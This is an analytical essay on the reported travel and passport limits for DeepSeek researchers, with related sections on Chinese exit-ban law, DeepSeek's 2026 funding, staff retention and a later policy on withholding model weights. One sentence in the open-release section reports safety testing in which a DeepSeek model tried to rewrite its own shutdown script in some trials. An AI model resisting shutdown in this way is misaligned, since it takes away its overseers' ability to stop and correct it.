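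Readers of the order disagree about how far the new power extends. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, describes Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive wherever national security may be at risk, not only after a breach of export rules. Timewell (2026) reads it more narrowly, as a power over citizens who have broken those rules. The wording favors Timewell's reading, because the technology clause begins by referring to a violation. The difference may matter little in practice, since the 2012 law already allowed bans on people who had broken no rule but "may endanger" the country. As of 6 November 2026, Timewell had found no implementing rules for the technology clause and no reported use of it.

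Article 4 of the cabinet order may also exceed the State Council's powers. Under China's Legislation Law, only the national legislature or its standing committee may restrict personal liberty, and Song cites the argument that exit bans do this. The government can point to Article 12 of the 2012 law, which also covers people whom "administrative regulations" bar from leaving, and a Chinese court is unlikely to side with the traveler.

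### Where the March 2025 claims belong

The March 2025 claims were that DeepSeek's parent, a private company, held passports to support a travel rule that DeepSeek's executives had given to some researchers. The Information's sources did not describe officials approving individual trips, and nobody reported that border officers had turned a DeepSeek employee away. The restrictions cannot have been based on the technology clause of Order 841, which took effect eighteen months later.

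The arrangement was unusual because a private company, High-Flyer, held the passports. The practice would have been ordinary at a state university, but in May 2026 Bloomberg still described it as unusual for the government to extend travel restrictions to private firms. High-Flyer's legal position was also weaker than a state employer's, because it had no public personnel system behind it and, as far as anyone reported, no staff who handled secrets. If the passports belonged to DeepSeek's researchers, High-Flyer was not their direct employer. Whether holding the passports broke Article 2 of the Passport Law would depend largely on whether the employees had agreed, and no employee has given a public account of that.

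### A passport handed over after a hint

Passport collection is harder to classify when officials never give an order. For example, a provincial official might remark to a manager at an AI company that it would be wise to look after the researchers' passports. The manager might then invite ten researchers to hand theirs in "voluntarily", and all ten might do so. Nobody has reported such a conversation at DeepSeek, but one could plausibly lead a private company to adopt a rule like High-Flyer's. The Next Web wrote that companies' policy and government guidance are hard to tell apart in practice. They may well feel the same to a researcher without a passport, but certain facts would distinguish them.

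The most important question is who decides when to return a passport. The company controls the rule if a manager can return one for a family holiday without asking anyone. If the manager must first ask a government office, the researcher needs prior approval from the state, and the company only holds the documents.

Whether the official gave advice or an order also depends on what the official said and could do. A general remark that the manager could safely ignore is advice to the employer. If the official named the ten researchers, set a deadline or mentioned the company's licences, that was an order, even if it was phrased politely.

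A resignation could also help show who imposed the restriction. An employer has no reason to keep a former employee's passport, so a company rule should end on the last day of work. If the company still keeps the passport, or returns it and border officers then stop the former employee, someone other than the employer is probably making the decision. The response to a researcher who refuses to hand over a passport in the first place would also be evidence. A transfer to a duller project would suggest a company rule, while a visit from the police would suggest that the restriction came from outside the company.

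The researchers' consent affects whether the company is holding the passports "illegally", though it counts for little if they expected to lose their jobs by refusing. It is irrelevant to whether the idea came from the state. On the facts as first given, an official hinted vaguely and made no threat, and the manager was free to return the passports, so this is a company rule that an official encouraged. It would become a state order once the manager needed an official's permission to return a passport.

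## What observers concluded, and how later events bear on it

Some commentators took the March 2025 story as a sign that the Chinese state was taking control of DeepSeek. Others thought that the company was protecting its trade secrets and staff, that the limits were meant to keep researchers from being arrested abroad, or that DeepSeek would soon stop releasing its models openly. More than one of these could be true, since one rule can serve several purposes. But they lead to different predictions, some of which can be checked against the events of 2026.

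### Was the state taking control?

ForkLog stated the takeover theory most bluntly, presenting DeepSeek's travel limits as the work of the Chinese authorities. Beijing did care a great deal about DeepSeek after R1, and Chinese state employers do routinely hold their staff's passports. But the theory also requires that officials were behind DeepSeek's own rule, and there is very little evidence of that. The Information's sources attributed only the investor screening to a government, and a province can decide who meets a company's leaders without running its research or managing its employees.

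Supporters of the theory can argue that private companies in China often act on official hints that leave no paper trail. That is a fair point, but nobody outside the company can test it. Supporters can also cite Bloomberg's report that by May 2026 the state itself required some AI staff, including people at DeepSeek, to get approval for trips abroad. But that rule is poor evidence about who was behind an order that DeepSeek's executives gave in early 2025, because it shows the state extending its control over the whole industry fourteen months later.

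Ownership is easier to check. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, and a government that wanted control could have tried to buy it then. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cited a source with knowledge of the deal who said the company had raised around 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). This valued it at about 400 billion yuan, including the new money. Earlier speculation was that the Big Fund, the state's main semiconductor fund, would lead the round. Instead, the largest backer was Liang Wenfeng, who put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money.

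*消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (杨, 2026), a short item on the Chinese site DoNews, lists the other large sums. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each. The central government's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund committed 1 billion.

According to the same item, outside investors invested through limited partnerships that Liang manages, rather than buying DeepSeek shares directly. They get financial information and priority in later rounds, but no votes. The only exception was the national fund, which invested directly and received voting rights. All the investors agreed not to sell for five years.

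杨 credits these terms only to foreign media. They probably come from The Information, where Yang, Liu and Osawa reported the same sum and an "unusual deal structure" a few hours earlier, citing two people with direct knowledge. Other reporting supports parts of the account. Jiang's sources support the total and Liang's share, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, Bloomberg, 2026) names Tencent, CATL and the national fund as investors.

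The partnerships also appear in company filings. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, traced 40 million yuan from a subsidiary of Korrun, a listed company, to a 2.9 billion yuan fund run by the investment firm Monolith. That fund put all its money into a Hangzhou partnership that holds a stake in DeepSeek and includes Tencent, NetEase and JD.com among its other partners. This confirms the route the money took but does not show who received voting rights. The claim that only the national fund received them seems to depend on The Information's two sources.

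If the claim is right, the state gained a say in DeepSeek but nothing close to control. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, 1 billion buys 0.25 per cent of the company. A small stake can still matter if it carries special rights. In 2021, a state-backed entity took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which came with a board seat. The accounts of DeepSeek's first round mention votes for the national fund, but not a board seat or a veto.

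State investors played a larger part in a later round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion from leading Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. This makes the takeover theory somewhat more plausible for the period after that round than for early 2025. But Chinese state funds invest in many companies they don't run, so it matters how much voting power, if any, these institutions received.

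These events show little sign of the provincial screening of March 2025. According to 杨, DeepSeek's own management vetted investors in the first round, checking who was behind the investing funds to keep out unwelcome backers. Zhejiang may have dropped its screening by then, continued it privately, or passed its preferences to the company. The national fund answers to Beijing, so its vote does not show that the province gained anything from the screening.

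### Was the company guarding secrets and staff?

The sources for the March 2025 article said the company imposed the limits to stop confidential information from leaking. Of the four explanations, this is the only one that comes from people who claimed to know about the rule. It also fits DeepSeek's situation, because a small group of researchers held most of the know-how behind a suddenly famous model, and any large AI company could offer them more money.

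By 2026, Liang was worried about losing employees. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) says that he told potential investors during a four-hour online meeting in May that they could invest only if they promised not to recruit his employees or encourage them to found competing companies. GMT Eight took this from a media platform affiliated with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr and warned that nobody had independently verified it. One of Jiang's sources also described an online meeting with investors that month, which supports the claim that the meeting took place but not that Liang set the condition.

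DeepSeek had lost several prominent researchers by then. The best known was Luo Fuli, a key contributor to V3, who joined the electronics company Xiaomi in late 2025 to lead its work on the MiMo models. GMT Eight reports that Xiaomi has since released models that beat DeepSeek's on several benchmarks, and that the departures contributed to Liang's decision to raise money.

Luo's move shows that holding passports is a poor way to keep staff. A researcher can leave DeepSeek for Xiaomi, Tencent or ByteDance without crossing a border, and these are the companies most able to use what the researcher knows. Holding passports also does little to protect secrets, because anyone determined to pass on a training method can do it by phone.

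One reply is that the travel limits address foreign rivals, while the no-recruitment condition addresses domestic ones. A researcher who wants to work in California has to leave China first, and foreign recruiters and competitors can learn a lot from a few days of casual conversation at a conference. Holding passports doesn't stop Chinese companies from hiring DeepSeek's staff, and the no-recruitment condition prevents some of that. Tencent, for example, develops its own models and hires aggressively, and it would learn more about the company as an investor. This makes the company's behavior fairly coherent, but the condition came more than a year after the travel limits and after well-known people had left. It is therefore better evidence of Liang's concerns in 2026 than of his executives' concerns in 2025.

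Some of Liang's reported remarks are in tension with this account. In a transcript that leaked in July 2026, he tells investors that China is not short of AI talent and that shortages of any kind of specialist are temporary, 林 reports. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. Even if it is accurate, a country can have plenty of good engineers while one of its companies struggles to replace the few who know how its next model works.

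### Were staff being shielded from arrest?

Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist state newspaper Global Times, is the clearest public advocate of keeping DeepSeek's staff at home for their own safety. In a post on 23 July 2026, he urged Liang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and other core members of both companies to stay away from the United States for some time, and to avoid the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). He feared that the US government would arrest them on invented charges of stealing intellectual property, to hurt their companies and frighten other Chinese scientists. China.com's *胡锡进提醒杨植麟梁文锋别去美国* (2026) quotes his post.

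Hu wrote during a dispute over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Bianews' *胡锡进：杨植麟、梁文锋别去美国* (2026) summarises the background he gave. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of using distillation to steal from American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks and raised the prospect of sanctions. Hu also cited the 2018 Meng Wanzhou case.

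DeepSeek's rule doesn't match the danger of arrest abroad on an American request very well. The March 2025 limits applied to researchers, but Meng was a senior executive, and an American prosecutor who wanted to pressure DeepSeek would presumably start with Liang. The limits also covered travel abroad in general, including to places where that risk is low. A worried employer could have warned staff about particular countries, as Hu did, and let them keep their passports.

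The rule's breadth is easier to defend than its focus on researchers, because the United States has extradition treaties with more than a hundred countries and Meng was only changing planes in Vancouver when she was arrested. DeepSeek's staff also had some reason to worry before Hu wrote. OpenAI had said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and the researchers who trained DeepSeek's models would be obvious witnesses, if not suspects.

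The Information's sources said the limits were meant to prevent leaks, and the summaries of their account do not mention arrest. Hu posted sixteen months later, as a commentator who did not claim to know either company's rules. His post shows that fear of arrest was a respectable concern in Beijing by mid-2026. The idea that DeepSeek's executives had protection from arrest in mind in early 2025 is a guess, though it could easily have been a secondary motive.

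### Did the limits foretell the end of open releases?

AI Tool Briefing came close to suggesting that a company that takes its researchers' passports is unlikely to keep releasing its models freely. It described an official line that treats the weights of advanced models like nuclear know-how. If Beijing held that view, DeepSeek's next step after restricting its staff would be to stop publishing weights.

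The argument doesn't account for the difference between the weights, which DeepSeek publishes, and its researchers' know-how. Know-how is the only advantage left to a company that gives away its finished models, so such a company has more reason to guard it than one that publishes nothing. Travel limits are therefore consistent with open releases.

DeepSeek continued to release its work openly for more than a year. In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, and in late April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 with weights that anyone could download. Liang pledged in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open-source models, according to Fan and Li. According to the leaked transcript, he called open release the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. He reportedly said that the published models were identical to those DeepSeek ran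 itself, and that publishing them gave employees a sense of achievement and won the company goodwill.

The best evidence for the prediction is a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, under which it might withhold its most advanced models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy in detail. The company will decide separately whether to offer a model as an online service and whether to release its weights. It compares each model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

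DeepSeek can release a model under standard procedures if it is weaker than the best open model in these areas. A model that matches or beats the best open model, but not the leading closed ones, needs safety measures, further testing and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will release its weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin below certain red lines. The classification works area by area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also notes, so a model that is mediocre overall could still fall under the strictest rule if it is very good at hacking.

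DeepSeek's stated reasons concern misuse by anyone who downloads a model, Chinese or foreign. On its website, the model runs behind safety filters on the company's servers. These filters don't come with the weights, and DeepSeek can do little about a model once people have downloaded and modified it, so it plans to test candidates for open release without the filters. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organization Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them.

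Growing concern about what open models can do explains the caution at DeepSeek and other companies better than a travel rule that DeepSeek's executives made in early 2025. Alibaba and Tencent also announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Safety could also be a convenient reason for DeepSeek to withhold a model. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might like to keep its best model for paying customers, and officials might prefer that foreigners not have it. Such motives could influence decisions under DeepSeek's policy, because it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and the company does not commit to publishing its full safety analysis of the most advanced models.

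It is also unclear how much the policy will change. 观察者网, a Shanghai news site, reports that many developers feared DeepSeek would end its open releases, although the document opens with a commitment to continue them. The site also found that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, a day after posting it. The company might have been correcting a mistake or reconsidering the policy. In the leaked transcript, Liang spoke of narrowing the gap with American models to six months, then three. As long as DeepSeek remains that far behind, the strictest tier will mostly affect models that are unusually strong in one dangerous area.

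Anyone who predicted in March 2025 that DeepSeek would soon stop releasing its models openly was wrong about V4. DeepSeek may still hold back a model someday, but predicting that would have been reasonable even without the passport reports.

### The cost to recruitment and research exchange

The limits, whatever their purpose, probably made DeepSeek less attractive to some researchers. Someone with a partner in Singapore or a former supervisor in Toronto has a reason to choose an employer that doesn't keep passports. How much this matters to DeepSeek depends on how many such people it needs.

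In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, examined the careers of the 223 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers, using the institutions listed on their publications. They found such records for 201 researchers. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and the other 90 had at least some connection to an institution elsewhere. Forty-nine, about a quarter of those with records, had a connection to an institution in the United States.

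DeepSeek could evidently build a world-class model with a team trained mostly in China, and travel limits do less harm to a team like that. Losing foreign-trained recruits would still hurt, since the 90 in the study are a large minority and the counts don't show who had the important ideas. Publication records can also miss a degree or a job that produced no papers. The study covers the people who worked on models up to R1, before anyone reported the travel limits, so it can't show whether recruitment suffered afterwards.

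The reported travel limits could also have reduced DeepSeek's participation in conferences. *Native Sparse Attention*, which describes a method for processing long texts with less computation, won one of the best paper awards at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna in the summer of 2025. Its authors, who included Liang, came from DeepSeek, Peking University and the University of Washington. Chinese technology media reported that the first author, Yuan Jingyang, spoke about the work at the conference. Yuan was a Peking University student who had worked on the paper as an intern at DeepSeek.

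If Yuan was there in person, at least one person with inside knowledge of DeepSeek's methods could travel to Europe four months after the passport story. That would rule out a travel ban on everyone connected with the company's research, though The Information never reported one. It would be weak evidence about whether full-time staff could travel, because the executives had restricted only some researchers, a student intern might never have handed in a passport, and an employer that holds passports can return one for an approved trip.

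A DeepSeek researcher's absence from a conference abroad would prove even less about travel limits. Researchers miss conferences because a visa comes late, a deadline is close or a university co-author can give the talk, and DeepSeek avoided most public events anyway. Its researcher Chen Deli did speak publicly in November 2025, at a conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang. A fall in attendance would be informative if DeepSeek's full-time authors had regularly presented abroad before March 2025 and then stopped, while authors from similar Chinese companies continued to do so. Even then, it would not show whether the company or the government had kept them at home.
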